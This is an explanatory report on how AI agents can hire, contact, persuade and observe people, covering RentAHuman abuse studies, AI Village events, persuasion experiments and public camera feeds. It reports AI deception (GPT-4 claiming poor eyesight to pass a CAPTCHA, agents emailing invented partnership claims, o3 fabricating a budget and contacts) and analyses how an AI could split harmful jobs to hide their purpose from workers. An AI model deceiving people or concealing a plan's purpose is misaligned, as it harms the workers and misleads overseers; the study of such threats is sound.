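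YeckehZaare instead used the label on each listing that identifies the type of requester. Of the 779 tasks, 676 were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". Users or the platform choose these labels, and outsiders can't check them. The label was nearly useless in February, when Mehta and Deshkumar found it was "human" on 300 of their 303 bounties, including all 99 programmatic ones.

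The two studies therefore probably err in opposite directions, since counting programmatic posts includes people who use scripts, while counting labels misses undeclared agents. Neither supports the idea that most customers are AI agents, and Liteplo doesn't claim that they are. "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents," he told Pérez Colomé. An investigation by Eva Wolfangel for the German newspaper Die Zeit cast even more doubt on whether agents were hiring anyone, according to Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog. That account is second-hand, and the vendor has its own products to promote.

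RentAHuman has shown that software can find a stranger, describe a job and pay on completion. It has produced little evidence that agents often decide by themselves to hire people, or that they manage those people well.

### People as sensors

Only 48.5% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required someone to act in the physical world. The rest resembled the online work on Mechanical Turk or an ordinary freelance site. Physical tasks made up 75% of the listings with an agent or bot label, compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. Requests for photographs appeared in 56.9% of the agent-labelled listings and 35.1% of the human-labelled ones. "Research fieldwork" accounted for 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings (41.7%), against 7.8% of the human-labelled ones.

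This would make sense if agents mainly lacked information about places. However, the evidence is thin. The 72 listings came from just 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could produce the whole pattern. YeckehZaare also chose the main comparison after seeing the data, and presents the difference as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

Mehta and Deshkumar describe a system in which people worked as sensors for a program. A service called GroundAssist posted at least seven bounties through the API. For one, a worker had to phone a public institution, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer, the number dialled and the time of the call to a web address. The program could then read the answer as sensor data. In another bounty, an account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with GPS coordinates.

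The researchers call GroundAssist a closed loop that runs without human review, but their evidence shows more clearly that this was attempted than that it worked. Some of the addresses for returning results could be reached over the internet. Others pointed to "localhost", which always means the computer being used, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the answer to their own machine. This suggests that software wrote the listing and that nobody checked whether the worker could reply.

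People hired to observe a place can go where no one has installed a camera, ask a question at the counter, or notice that the shop next door has a better view. But they cost far more per observation than cameras and can make things up. Hiring someone might make sense when an agent needs one fact about a particular building, but existing cameras would be much better for tracking traffic on a hundred streets every minute.

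### Abuse and screening

Mehta and Deshkumar were mainly interested in misuse. The two of them read all 303 bounties separately and marked those that were relevant to security, then sorted these by type. They agreed closely. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 for whether a bounty was relevant and 0.81 for its type. They settled the remaining cases by discussion and left out any on which they couldn't agree. The result was six classes of abuse:

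- **Account fraud:** creating accounts on other services in bulk.
- **Impersonation:** standing in for another person professionally, for example in job interviews.
- **Reconnaissance:** gathering or confirming information about places, organisations or people.
- **Social media manipulation:** following or commenting for money.
- **Bypassing login checks:** helping someone get around the codes that protect accounts.
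- **Referral fraud:** signing up for financial services to collect bonuses.

The median price across all the bounties was $25 per worker, after the researchers removed two joke listings priced at around a million dollars each. The paper's abstract presents this as the price of abuse, but the figure includes harmless bounties. Prices for abusive work ranged from about $1 for following an account to $60 an hour for impersonation.

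The number of abusive bounties is uncertain, because the classes add up to 35 but the total is given as 51 elsewhere in the paper. Some of the labels are also debatable. The reconnaissance class includes the calls about opening hours. Another bounty was for meeting a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink, and both researchers marked it as security-relevant, although it could have been posted by a stalker or by a friend playing a joke.

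Even 51 out of 303, about one in six, would not be unusual for online labour. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research that classed around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a mainstream freelance site, as abusive. They argue that RentAHuman is new because it combines an API, escrow, open access on the ordinary web and physical tasks of any kind, so a program can do the recruiting that used to take a criminal time and contacts. Advertising a job this way does take less effort, but many of the platform's listings attracted nobody.

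The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging bounties that mention creating accounts or that move the conversation to a private messaging app. The rules flagged 52 bounties, of which the researchers labelled 51 abusive and one harmless. These results probably overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the 303 bounties and tested them on the same bounties. They also re-examined two borderline bounties that the rules had flagged and added them to the abusive group. A fair test would use new bounties written by people who knew that screening existed. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules, and they offer the rules only as a minimum.

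Still, several of the bounties were so blatant that almost any filter would have stopped them. One asked for a hundred new accounts with shared passwords and stayed online throughout. The platform seemed to have no moderation in those first two weeks, and some of the worst listings had its "certified" badge.

### What limits hired labour?

Liteplo's Y Combinator profile contains the phrase "turning humans into API's endpoints". Endpoints are the addresses to which programs send requests, and people are much harder to use than ordinary ones.

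An agent can't see whether anyone did the work, and the worker's evidence may mislead it, as with the bakery photograph. Requesters therefore ask for more proof. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1% of tasks required a photo, 26.6% a video and 30.9% some proof of the worker's identity, while 19.4% required work or evidence on several occasions. Workers give up time and privacy to meet these demands, which isn't clear from the advertised price. The data don't show that the demands put people off, though they may. Listings with heavier demands had slightly fewer applicants per place, but the link disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been online.

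The agent could hire two people who don't know each other to do the same job, then compare their reports. If one worker in ten sends a false report, two independent workers would both do so only about one time in a hundred. But the job would cost twice as much, and when the workers disagreed, the agent would have to decide whom to believe or pay for a third.

Workers have reason to distrust the requester too. In Mehta and Deshkumar's study, a researcher applied for a bounty that paid people to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Escrow didn't protect the researcher because it covers only workers the requester has accepted, and the requester had already gained the follow. Futurism reported that a man who took a job releasing a lobster also said he was never paid. Experiences like these could drive away the more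 reliable workers, who have other ways to earn money.

Hiring someone for a single errand is cheap compared with paying for sustained work. A $25 bounty costs about eighty times as much as the average x402 payment, but ten people working eight hours a day at the Dallas photographer's rate of $30 an hour would cost $2,400 a day. An operator could afford that for a short project, but an agent with only its own earnings would first need a business that made enough to cover it. Almost all the known cases of agents hiring people are one-off tasks, apart from a few AI-run shops that have taken on staff.

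People are also slower than software. In the TaskRabbit test, the worker answered within minutes, but the CAPTCHA still expired. Landes describes a $40 job to collect a parcel that attracted 30 applicants and remained undone after two days. More applicants don't necessarily make a job go faster, since someone still has to choose one, agree on the details and wait for them to turn up. Physical arrangements can fail on the hirer's side as well as the worker's. When Rogers arrived to collect flyers, they weren't there. Someone at the pickup point would have noticed at once, but an agent that relied on its own records would have sent the next worker to the same place.

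Finally, workers can refuse, ask questions or tell someone. The TaskRabbit worker asked whether the customer was a robot. Rogers hesitated over the flowers, resisted ten messages and then described the episode in a national magazine. This matters little for a harmless job such as photographing a bakery, but it may be the most important limit on an operator or AI system with a harmful plan, because each person hired is a possible witness with a record of the messages and the payment. Workers also have a reason to be careful, since they could face legal trouble for what they do on a client's behalf.

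### Splitting a job so that nobody sees its purpose

Workers can refuse or report a harmful plan only if they recognise it, and a requester can make this difficult by dividing the work among several people. Suppose a company wants to open a café and take customers from an existing one. It could pay one person to photograph the menu, another to count the customers at lunchtime and a third to ask about rents on the street. The owner of the existing café might object to the plan as a whole, but each worker would see only an ordinary small job.

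The same thing can happen with plans far worse than competition. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see their immediate instructions but not the objective behind them. They outline a hypothetical fraud in which two people each contribute a part without knowing of each other, though they did not observe such a project on the platform. Asking questions wouldn't help workers much, because the requester can invent a harmless explanation, as GPT-4 did when it claimed to have poor eyesight. Some people don't even need an explanation, such as the person who walked in circles outside Porto's city hall for €9.

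Human organisations have long split work into tasks too small to reveal the customer. Kauffman, the former Mechanical Turk worker, warned in an earlier article that people who had done online data work might have worked with the US military without knowing it. An AI agent could make this practice easier because it can write dozens of separate job descriptions in a minute and handle all the conversations. A human organiser would need time, or assistants who might tell others.

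However, splitting a job makes it more likely to fail, because each extra part can go wrong. If a project has ten parts and each worker has a 90% chance of delivering what was asked, the chance that all ten succeed at the first attempt is only about 35%. The agent can advertise the failed parts again, but that takes time and creates more witnesses. It also has to fit the results together without anyone on site who understands the goal. Keeping the job's purpose secret also makes workers less able to correct a wrong address or suggest an easier way.

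Some work also can't be divided into tasks that each seem innocent. A person who pretends to be someone else in a job interview knows it is a deception, however little they know about the employer. In many plans, the last step, which brings the parts together, would look suspicious to whoever carried it out. Workers may also realize afterwards what they helped with. Someone who sees a building on the news a week after photographing it could take the request and the payment record to the police. This may help catch the person responsible, but it comes too late to prevent the harm.

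The marketplace can notice a pattern more easily than any worker can, because it can compare all the jobs that come from one account, payment method or set of near-identical descriptions. But it would have to look for such patterns deliberately. All seven of Mehta and Deshkumar's screening rules apply to one bounty at a time, so a harmful project would pass if each of its parts looked harmless.

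## How can an AI agent contact people, and what will they do when asked?

An AI agent can email, text or telephone people directly to ask for help, without using a marketplace, and some of them will help for free. Sending these messages costs very little, but getting people to read, believe and act on them is harder.

### Email and text messages

An agent can send email from its operator's ordinary account, or through a mail service whose API takes an address, a subject line and the text. The recipient's email provider then decides whether to deliver the message. Providers such as Gmail check that the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @) has authorised the server that sent it, and consider the sender's history. A new domain that suddenly emails thousands of strangers looks like a spammer, even if its messages are well written.

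An agent can text someone by sending a telephony company such as Twilio the sender's number, the recipient's number and the message. US phone companies require businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register their name and the purpose of the messages, and they block unregistered senders. An agent can easily use a number its operator has registered, but it would have trouble getting a registered number on its own.

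In the AI Village, a public project of AI Digest, AI agents pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access. To phone venues in 2025, some of them tried to open accounts with Twilio, Google Voice and other services, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. The usual obstacles were CAPTCHAs and demands for identification or an existing phone number.

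Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting a poverty project and a game. Only dozens got through, because the other addresses didn't exist. Most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Later, when the operators asked for "acts of kindness", the agents sent strangers thank-you notes that some recipients considered spam. The operators eventually told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

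An agent's emails may not reach even the people who want them. In February 2026, Village agents recruited volunteers to clean up parks and emailed them confirmations, but filters quarantined many of the emails, according to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*.

### How software holds a phone conversation

A phone call uses the same kind of API, but the software has to listen and reply in real time:

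1. The agent's software asks the telephony company to dial a number. When someone answers, the company streams the sound to the software.
2. The software judges when the person has finished speaking, often from a short silence.
3. A speech recognition program turns the sound into text.
4. The language model reads the conversation so far and starts writing a reply.
5. A speech synthesis program reads the first words aloud while the model is still writing the rest.

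The hardest part is doing this quickly. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation, and after a second or so of silence they may wonder whether the line has dropped. Suppose the software waits 0.3 seconds to be sure the person has finished, recognition takes 0.15 seconds, the model needs 0.4 seconds to produce its first words, synthesis takes 0.15 seconds and the network adds 0.1 seconds. These short delays add up to 1.1 seconds.

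Developers can shorten the delay before the agent replies by using a single model that takes in and produces audio, instead of separate programs for speech recognition and synthesis. They can also use a smaller model, but it may give worse answers. When the agent has to look something up, it can say "let me check" to fill the pause. It must also stop talking when the other person interrupts, and keep track of how much of its reply they heard.

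Agents built for other work can be far too slow for live speech. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes a public event in June 2026 where Village agents spoke to the audience through speech synthesis. One agent took 69 seconds to deliver its opening line because it was reorganising its memory when the cue came, and another went silent twice.

### From Duplex to today's calling agents

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system for phoning businesses, by playing recordings of it booking a haircut and asking a restaurant about a table. It said "um" like a person, and the people who answered didn't seem to realise they were talking to software. After critics objected, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. Duplex could handle only a few narrow tasks, including asking about holiday hours, so it would have suited the bakery errand if the bakery had answered its phone.

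Duplex also depended on people. Google told the New York Times in 2019 that human callers started about 25% of the calls, and that a person stepped in during about 15% of the others. By those figures, software handled about 64% of calls from start to finish (0.75 × 0.85), though some of those calls may not have produced a booking.

Language models have since made calling agents more flexible. In 2025 Google began offering, through its search engine, to call local businesses and ask about prices and availability. It later added calls to check whether shops had a product in stock. Other developers can build a calling agent for almost any purpose using services rented from other companies. There is little good public evidence of how often these newer calls succeed, and the Duplex figures are too old to show what current agents can do.

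An AI agent that can make phone calls still needs people to answer, and many ignore unknown numbers. Phone companies also label some calls as likely spam. Large US phone companies must attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, showing how sure they are that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. This makes numbers harder to fake, but a fraudster who rents a number in the normal way can still get the highest confidence rating.

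### Consent and disclosure rules for artificial voices

In the United States, the main rule is about consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act bans calls to residential lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand or an exception applies (FCC, 2024). It also restricts such calls to cellphones. According to Shankaran (2026), founder of the voice-agent company CallSphere, callers must also identify the organisation responsible and provide a way to opt out.

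The consent rule generally doesn't cover calls to a bakery's business landline, but many small businesses use a cellphone, and an agent can't always tell from the number which it is calling. A trial judge could also reject the FCC's ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial judges don't have to accept the agency's reading of this law.

No general federal rule requires the voice to say that it is an AI. The FCC proposed one in September 2024, but Shankaran reports that it still wasn't final in May 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the proposal covers only outgoing calls, so a company could still have an AI answer its customer service line without telling callers.

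In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to loosen the consent rule so that political callers could use artificial voices on cellphones without consent. It argued that this would help campaigns reach more voters in more languages (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Opponents pointed to the 2024 primaries, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested they not vote. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that by late October the FCC had told Reuters it had "zero plans" to act on the request, which left the consent rule in place.

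Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An AI that phones a restaurant in Paris to book a table should therefore say that it is an AI, but US federal law might not require this for the same call in Chicago. An older EU directive also requires individuals' consent for automated marketing calls.

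### Changing minds and getting signatures

Most experiments on persuasion by language models measure opinions, and several have found shifts of 10 percentage points or more. An agent that needs something done has to change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this directly. The researchers recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and had AI models try to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To count as signing, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

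The comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, people who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than the comparison group. In the second, with 9,950 responses and a different set of persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. These are large effects for a short conversation, but they don't show that an AI works better than a leaflet or a human canvasser, because the comparison group had neither.

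Requests for money and effort had smaller effects. In the first experiment, the AI conversation raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by £0.08 on average. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked about the petition made 2.3 more clicks. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition about child poverty.

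In the second experiment, telling the model to pack its arguments with information changed people's opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine several techniques, such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points. Across models and strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. They compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

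They also found that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An agent that needs help might therefore do better to find people who already agree with it than to try to persuade sceptics.

Some changes of opinion last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people by some of the same researchers, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. But people whose opinions stay changed may not keep helping, which takes more time than the minute needed to sign a petition.

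Few experiments compare AI directly with human persuaders. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two that did, with 658 and 642 people, in which charity appeals written by language models outperformed those written by humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other petition experiments and found that their own effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing, though the studies differed a great deal.

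Hackenburg and colleagues paid all their participants to talk to the AI. An agent that contacts strangers must first get their attention, which the researchers suggest may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right argument.

### Getting people to a park

The AI Village tested this in public. In May 2025, four of its agents set out to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents chose the goal themselves, after the operators hinted that just writing a story was a bit unambitious and someone on Twitter suggested an event. Twenty-three people came to the event in San Francisco's Dolores Park on June 18.

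The agents wrote the story, made the slides and a sign-up form, and promoted the event on Twitter. Through one of their posts they found a host, Larissa Schiavo, who worked with an organisation that studies AI welfare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed her within 15 minutes with the time, the place and a description of her role, as she recounts in *PRIMARY HOPE*. When the audience reached a part of the story that made no sense, the agents rewrote the slides on the spot.

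The agents were much worse at finding a venue for the event. OpenAI's o3, which was in charge of this, invented a budget and sent one email to a venue in 26 days. It also made up a list of 93 contacts, and all four agents spent four days looking for it. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a log summarised by an AI, records that an operator eventually told them to stop looking for venues, pick a public park and focus on getting people to come.

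People kept helping the agents until the end. Viewers taught them to paste web links instead of typing them from memory, and the operators arranged for someone to film the event. Schiavo brought a laptop and an internet connection, read the story aloud and counted the audience's votes. The agents tried to order her a pizza but had no credit card. By coincidence, a running group nearby offered its leftover pizzas.

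The guests were also unusually willing to attend. Schiavo writes that they were mostly people she knew and others interested in AI safety. She agreed to host largely out of curiosity, and expected many people to ignore the request as spam. The event shows that agents, with considerable help, can bring a small, sympathetic group to a place, but it is weak evidence that they could do the same with ordinary strangers.

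Newer models haven't attracted more people to their events. The park clean-up in February 2026 had 13 sign-ups. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for helpers, and a volunteer who liked the idea did much of the promotion and recruited a group. For the June 2026 event, more than 70 people said they would come, but 15 did, even though Schiavo had signed the venue contract, done the shopping and hosted again.

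Fundraising also went badly. Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025, when viewers could chat with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), an agent in the 2026 drive, reported $115 from three supporters by day 371 of the project. The operators titled their account of that drive *More capable AI, less money raised*. The two drives differed too much for a fair comparison, but the results fit the idea that attention is the main obstacle. A better model can write a better appeal, but people get used to hearing from an AI.

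### The parade that didn't exist

A website in Pakistan, My Spirit Halloween, attracted a far larger crowd by mistake. On October 31, 2024, people lined O'Connell Street in Dublin to watch a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. They had seen or heard about a listing on the site, which ranked high in Google's results. The Irish Times (2024) put the crowd in the thousands, while BBC News' *Website owner says Dublin Halloween parade listing a 'mistake'* put it in the hundreds. The police told everyone to go home.

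It is unclear how much AI had to do with it. The site's owner, Nazir Ali, said that a member of his team had found a listing for an earlier parade and assumed it would happen again. He told Wired that AI was "10 per cent or 20 per cent" involved in the content and people did the rest (The Irish Post, 2024). The newsletter Indicator guessed that a language model had invented the parade while summarising Halloween events around the world. Ciarán O'Connor, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a lot of AI-generated text on the site, fake Facebook pages promoting the parade, and real photographs of earlier parades, according to Futurism.

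Ali had a reason to play down the use of AI, but AI-generated text elsewhere on the site doesn't show that a model invented this event. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, overstates AI's role when it says that a language model caused the crowd "without even trying". Even if a model wrote the listing, people published it, Google ranked it and social media users spread it, and no AI agent was trying to gather anyone.

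The case is better evidence about crowds than about AI. A believable, prominently placed listing for a free parade drew far more people than weeks of work by the Village agents. An agent could easily write such a listing, but it couldn't count on the listing ranking high in search results or being widely shared. The people who came also wanted only to watch, and they left once they learned there was no parade.

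### Can an AI system win loyal helpers?

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that an AI system with large and harmful plans would need to do more than trick people. He accepted that it might get some gullible people to send money or reveal secrets, but he thought it would need co-conspirators to work for months or years and hide the project from their friends and families. People trust old friends more than strangers, and find conversations in person more persuasive than calls or emails. An AI has no friends or family and can't meet anyone, so Lee found it hard to imagine how it could inspire that much loyalty.

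The user campaign to bring back GPT-4o is the best evidence against part of this argument. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people demanded its return that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that GPT-4o only flattered users by reflex, so an AI that deliberately set out to win supporters could do much better.

The campaign shows that people can become strongly attached to an AI system they have never met, which weakens Lee's point about friendship. But these users were openly asking a company to keep a product they liked. They didn't have to hide anything from their families, and posting a complaint or cancelling a subscription takes little effort. There is also no sign that GPT-4o organised them. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

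Supporters like these might still help an AI system, since they could make a company reluctant to shut it down even if none of them would join a conspiracy. The system could also pay for some kinds of help instead of inspiring loyalty. Lee's objection remains strong for work that takes months of secrecy and commitment, which neither the persuasion experiments nor the Village events tested.

Schiavo comes closest to a long-term helper, since she hosted both the 2025 and 2026 events. She worked openly and in contact with the operators, but used her own judgement. After the first event, she offered to buy supplies for a second from whatever list the agents sent, but wrote that if they asked for whale milk and no napkins, she might have to leave out the milk and bring napkins anyway.

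## What can an AI agent see through traffic cameras and other public sensors?

An AI agent can sometimes find out what a street looks like without paying or persuading anyone. Road agencies publish images from thousands of traffic cameras to help drivers avoid jams, and software can download the same images. Other public feeds provide weather data, the positions of aircraft and ships, and satellite images.

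### How camera images reach software

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's main roads, calls its public cameras JamCams. A program can request a list of all the cameras, or of those near a given point, from TfL's API. According to *How to get road image through jamcam*, a thread on TfL's developer forum, each entry contains the camera's name and coordinates and the web addresses of a still image and a short video lasting a few seconds. The program can then download the image or the video.

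TfL (2016) announced that the images and clips would normally update every five minutes. About 90% of the 950 cameras were available at the time. The public clip stops updating while TfL's controllers are using a camera, and a blank image replaces any clip more than 15 minutes old, so a camera may go blank during an event of interest, such as an accident.

The API supplies only the latest image. When a developer asked for the previous three hours from one camera, the reply in *JamCam multiple historic images* did not identify a public archive, so an agent that needs past images has to save each one as it appears. TfL's licence, *Transport Data Service*, allows free reuse, including for commercial purposes, and up to 500 calls a minute for each feed. At that rate, a program could fetch an image from all 950 cameras in under two minutes.

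New York State's travel information service, 511NY, is stricter. Its API returns a list of all its cameras in one call, but requires a key and limits developers to ten calls a minute, according to 511NY's *API Documentation*. The state transport department's *Developer's Access Agreement* requires applicants to describe their intended product and its market. The department reviews requests case by case, charges nothing and can order an immediate halt to any particular use. An operator with a traffic app would probably get access, but an agent acting without its operator would need to invent a product, and could be found out if the department checked.

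Feeds differ widely between states. Pennsylvania offers live video from over 950 cameras to people who fill in a request form, according to PennDOT's *Developer Resources*. In California, the interval between stills ranges from one minute to 24 hours, and some cameras also provide up to 12 earlier images (Caltrans' *CCTV Field Short Description*). Feeds can also change without warning. Iowa DOT (2026) moved its cameras to new web addresses on May 20 and told users eight days later. The move would have broken an ordinary script, but an AI agent might have found the new addresses itself.

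### Why a camera can measure traffic but lose a car

Suppose a camera shows 100 metres of road. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it stays in view for 7.2 seconds. If the camera produces one still every five minutes, or 300 seconds, the chance that the still includes the car is

7.2 ÷ 300 = 2.4%

A five-second clip is slightly more likely to show the car. The clip only has to overlap with part of the 7.2 seconds the car is in view, which gives a window of 12.2 seconds and a chance of about 4%.

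To follow the car, the agent has to see it more than once. If the car passes ten such cameras whose timings are unrelated, there is about a 22% chance that it appears in at least one image, but only about a 2% chance that it appears in two or more. The agent would then have to recognise the same car in two small pictures.

The same stills measure congestion well, because the agent doesn't need to find any particular car. If 600 cars an hour pass at 50 km/h, an image shows 1.2 cars on average. If traffic slows to 5 km/h and the same number pass each hour, each car stays in view for 72 seconds and the average rises to 12. One image is usually enough to tell a clear road from a jam like that, and most jams last longer than five minutes.

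Some cameras update far more often. New York City's public feeds produce a new image every two to seven seconds, according to *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), so nearly every car in the example would appear at least once. But low resolution limits what an agent can see. *A Vision-Based Analysis of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Turkcan, Tavori and colleagues, 2026) found that 770 of the city's 910 cameras produced images of 352 by 240 pixels, about 4% of the pixels in a full high-definition frame. *Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics* (2019), which used the cameras to count pedestrians, describes the images as too coarse to identify anyone.

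An agent can use public traffic cameras to learn about conditions, such as whether a bridge is flooded or whether traffic is likely to delay a delivery van. To follow a person, it would need frequent images, enough detail to recognise the person or their car, and cameras along most of the route. Few open feeds provide all three, though an unusual vehicle, such as a bright yellow crane, would be much easier to follow than a silver hatchback.

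### How reliably can models read the images?

New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, which gave researchers a good test of whether traffic cameras can detect a change in traffic. Zuo and colleagues collected 9.1 million images from 936 cameras, taken in the first four months of both 2024 and 2025, and used an object-detection model to count vehicles and people. They found 9% fewer cars on weekdays inside the charging zone. The transport authority, which has 110 sensors at the zone's entrances, reported an 11% fall in vehicles entering. The two figures measure different things, but they are close enough to suggest that free, blurry camera images can track a real change across a city.

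Controllers can turn and zoom many of the cameras, and a camera that turns from a busy avenue to a side street makes traffic seem to vanish. More than half of New York's cameras kept a fixed view. For the others, the researchers used software to group each camera's images by viewpoint and kept only the largest group.

Watching a whole city doesn't take much computing power. Turkcan and colleagues processed their feeds on a single machine with two graphics processors. Their detector found just under half of the vehicles in a standard set of test photographs at low resolution. A detector that always misses half the cars can still measure relative changes in traffic, because its count falls by 10% when traffic falls by 10%. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a particular van was present. The researchers warn that their counts include parked cars and may not match journey times.

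An agent can also show the images to a general vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text and can answer questions it wasn't specifically programmed to answer. Yang, Xu and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding*, tested a small model on short public traffic videos from Georgia, Virginia and California. With detailed instructions, it recognised clear weather in 95% of clips and snow in all of them, but rain in only 71%. Replacing a simple prompt with a detailed one increased the number of clips in which it recognised congested traffic coming towards the camera from four out of ten to all ten, though ten clips are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere.

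Other sensors helped with the hardest cases. The model with detailed instructions never correctly identified a road fully wet from melted snow using video alone, but it got every case right when it also had readings such as temperature and humidity. An agent could often get camera images and weather readings from the same place. Alaska 511's *API Documentation*, for example, lists weather stations and road conditions alongside cameras.

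Models are worse at counting and fine detail. *Answer with Evidence* (2026) found that general models answer questions about roadside scenes fluently but list the objects in them unreliably; one small model scored 30.3% for count accuracy. In *UDVideoQA* (2026), models called a white X painted on the road a diamond, a bicycle symbol and an arrow. Specialised models can do better. *ExpressMind* (2026) reports that a model trained for expressways achieved accuracy and recall above 90% on tasks such as spotting stopped vehicles and pedestrians on the road.

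A language model can also misreport accurate measurements. Zuo and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 their finished statistics and asked for a report. With a simple prompt, 86% of the claims they checked had no support in the data. With expert examples and strict instructions, 67% still had none. Current models are probably much more accurate than Gemini 1.5, which is several generations old. An agent can also avoid most of the problem by having ordinary code copy the numbers into the report.

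### Licence-plate networks and private cameras

Unlike open traffic cameras, licence-plate readers take a sharp, close picture of each passing vehicle, convert the plate to text and store it with the time and place. Someone with access to a network of readers can search for a plate and get a list of its past sightings.

The largest US network belongs to Flock Safety, which sells cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched data from more than 83,000 of Flock's cameras, many in other states, while looking for a woman who had had an abortion. The officer had a police account, and reporters found out about the search because the system had kept a record of it. An agent without an authorised account would have to get one by deception or persuade an account holder to run the search.

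Digital Recognition Network, another US company, collects plate sightings from cameras on vehicles such as repossession agents' cars. It sells access to customers outside the police, including lenders, insurers and private investigators. Customers must state a lawful purpose, but they could lie about it.

Public agencies often operate both public traffic cameras and plate readers but keep the two separate. London uses plate readers to enforce its congestion charge, but Transport for London's open-data licence excludes personal data and forbids using programs to extract information from the Congestion Charging website without written permission.

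Doorbell, shop and office cameras could fill many of the gaps between traffic cameras. Their owners normally view the footage through an account with the manufacturer, and an agent can do the same if its operator owns the camera or the owner shares access. Otherwise the agent has to ask the owner for access or pay someone to go and take a photograph.

### Cameras left open by mistake

Strangers can view some private cameras because an owner or installer connected them to the internet without requiring a password. In 2025 the security company Bitsight found more than 40,000 such cameras streaming live images, including some in homes, offices and factories. About 14,000 were in the United States and 7,000 in Japan. This is a minimum, since Bitsight could count only the cameras its scans recognised.

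Manufacturers' mistakes can expose many customers at once. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2013 that flaws in cameras made by TRENDnet had let hackers post live video from nearly 700 of them, including views of sleeping babies. It later took action against Verkada, a security camera company, after an intruder gained access to more than 150,000 of its customers' cameras in 2021, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. In November 2025 South Korean police announced that they had arrested four people suspected of breaking into more than 120,000 cameras, mostly by exploiting weak passwords.

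The Bitsight count covers cameras that were open, while the Verkada and South Korean cases involved people breaking in. Both kinds of access can seriously harm the people on camera. But open cameras are a poor way to observe a chosen place, because they are scattered at random and their owners may secure them at any time. Even 40,000 is a tiny fraction of the world's security cameras. Breaking in gives an agent more choice of cameras, but it is a crime and requires hacking skills as well as the ability to read a feed.

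### Aircraft, ships, weather and satellites

Most aircraft in busy airspace must broadcast their identity and position about once a second. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal, and networks of volunteers combine their data online. The OpenSky Network lets researchers download positions for free, usually within seconds. The data don't show who is on board. Owners of private jets can ask the US aviation authority to remove their planes from its data feed, but volunteer networks such as ADS-B Exchange collect the signals themselves and still show those planes. A student, Jack Sweeney, became famous in 2022 for a simple program that posted the movements of Elon Musk's jet.

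Large ships on international voyages broadcast their positions too, typically every few seconds while moving. Receivers on the coast pick up these broadcasts from several dozen kilometres away, and some volunteer networks share the data for free. Satellites cover ships farther out, and companies sell those positions. But crews can switch the transmitter off or send a false position. Fernando Paolo and colleagues at Global Fishing Watch compared broadcasts with satellite images and estimated in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

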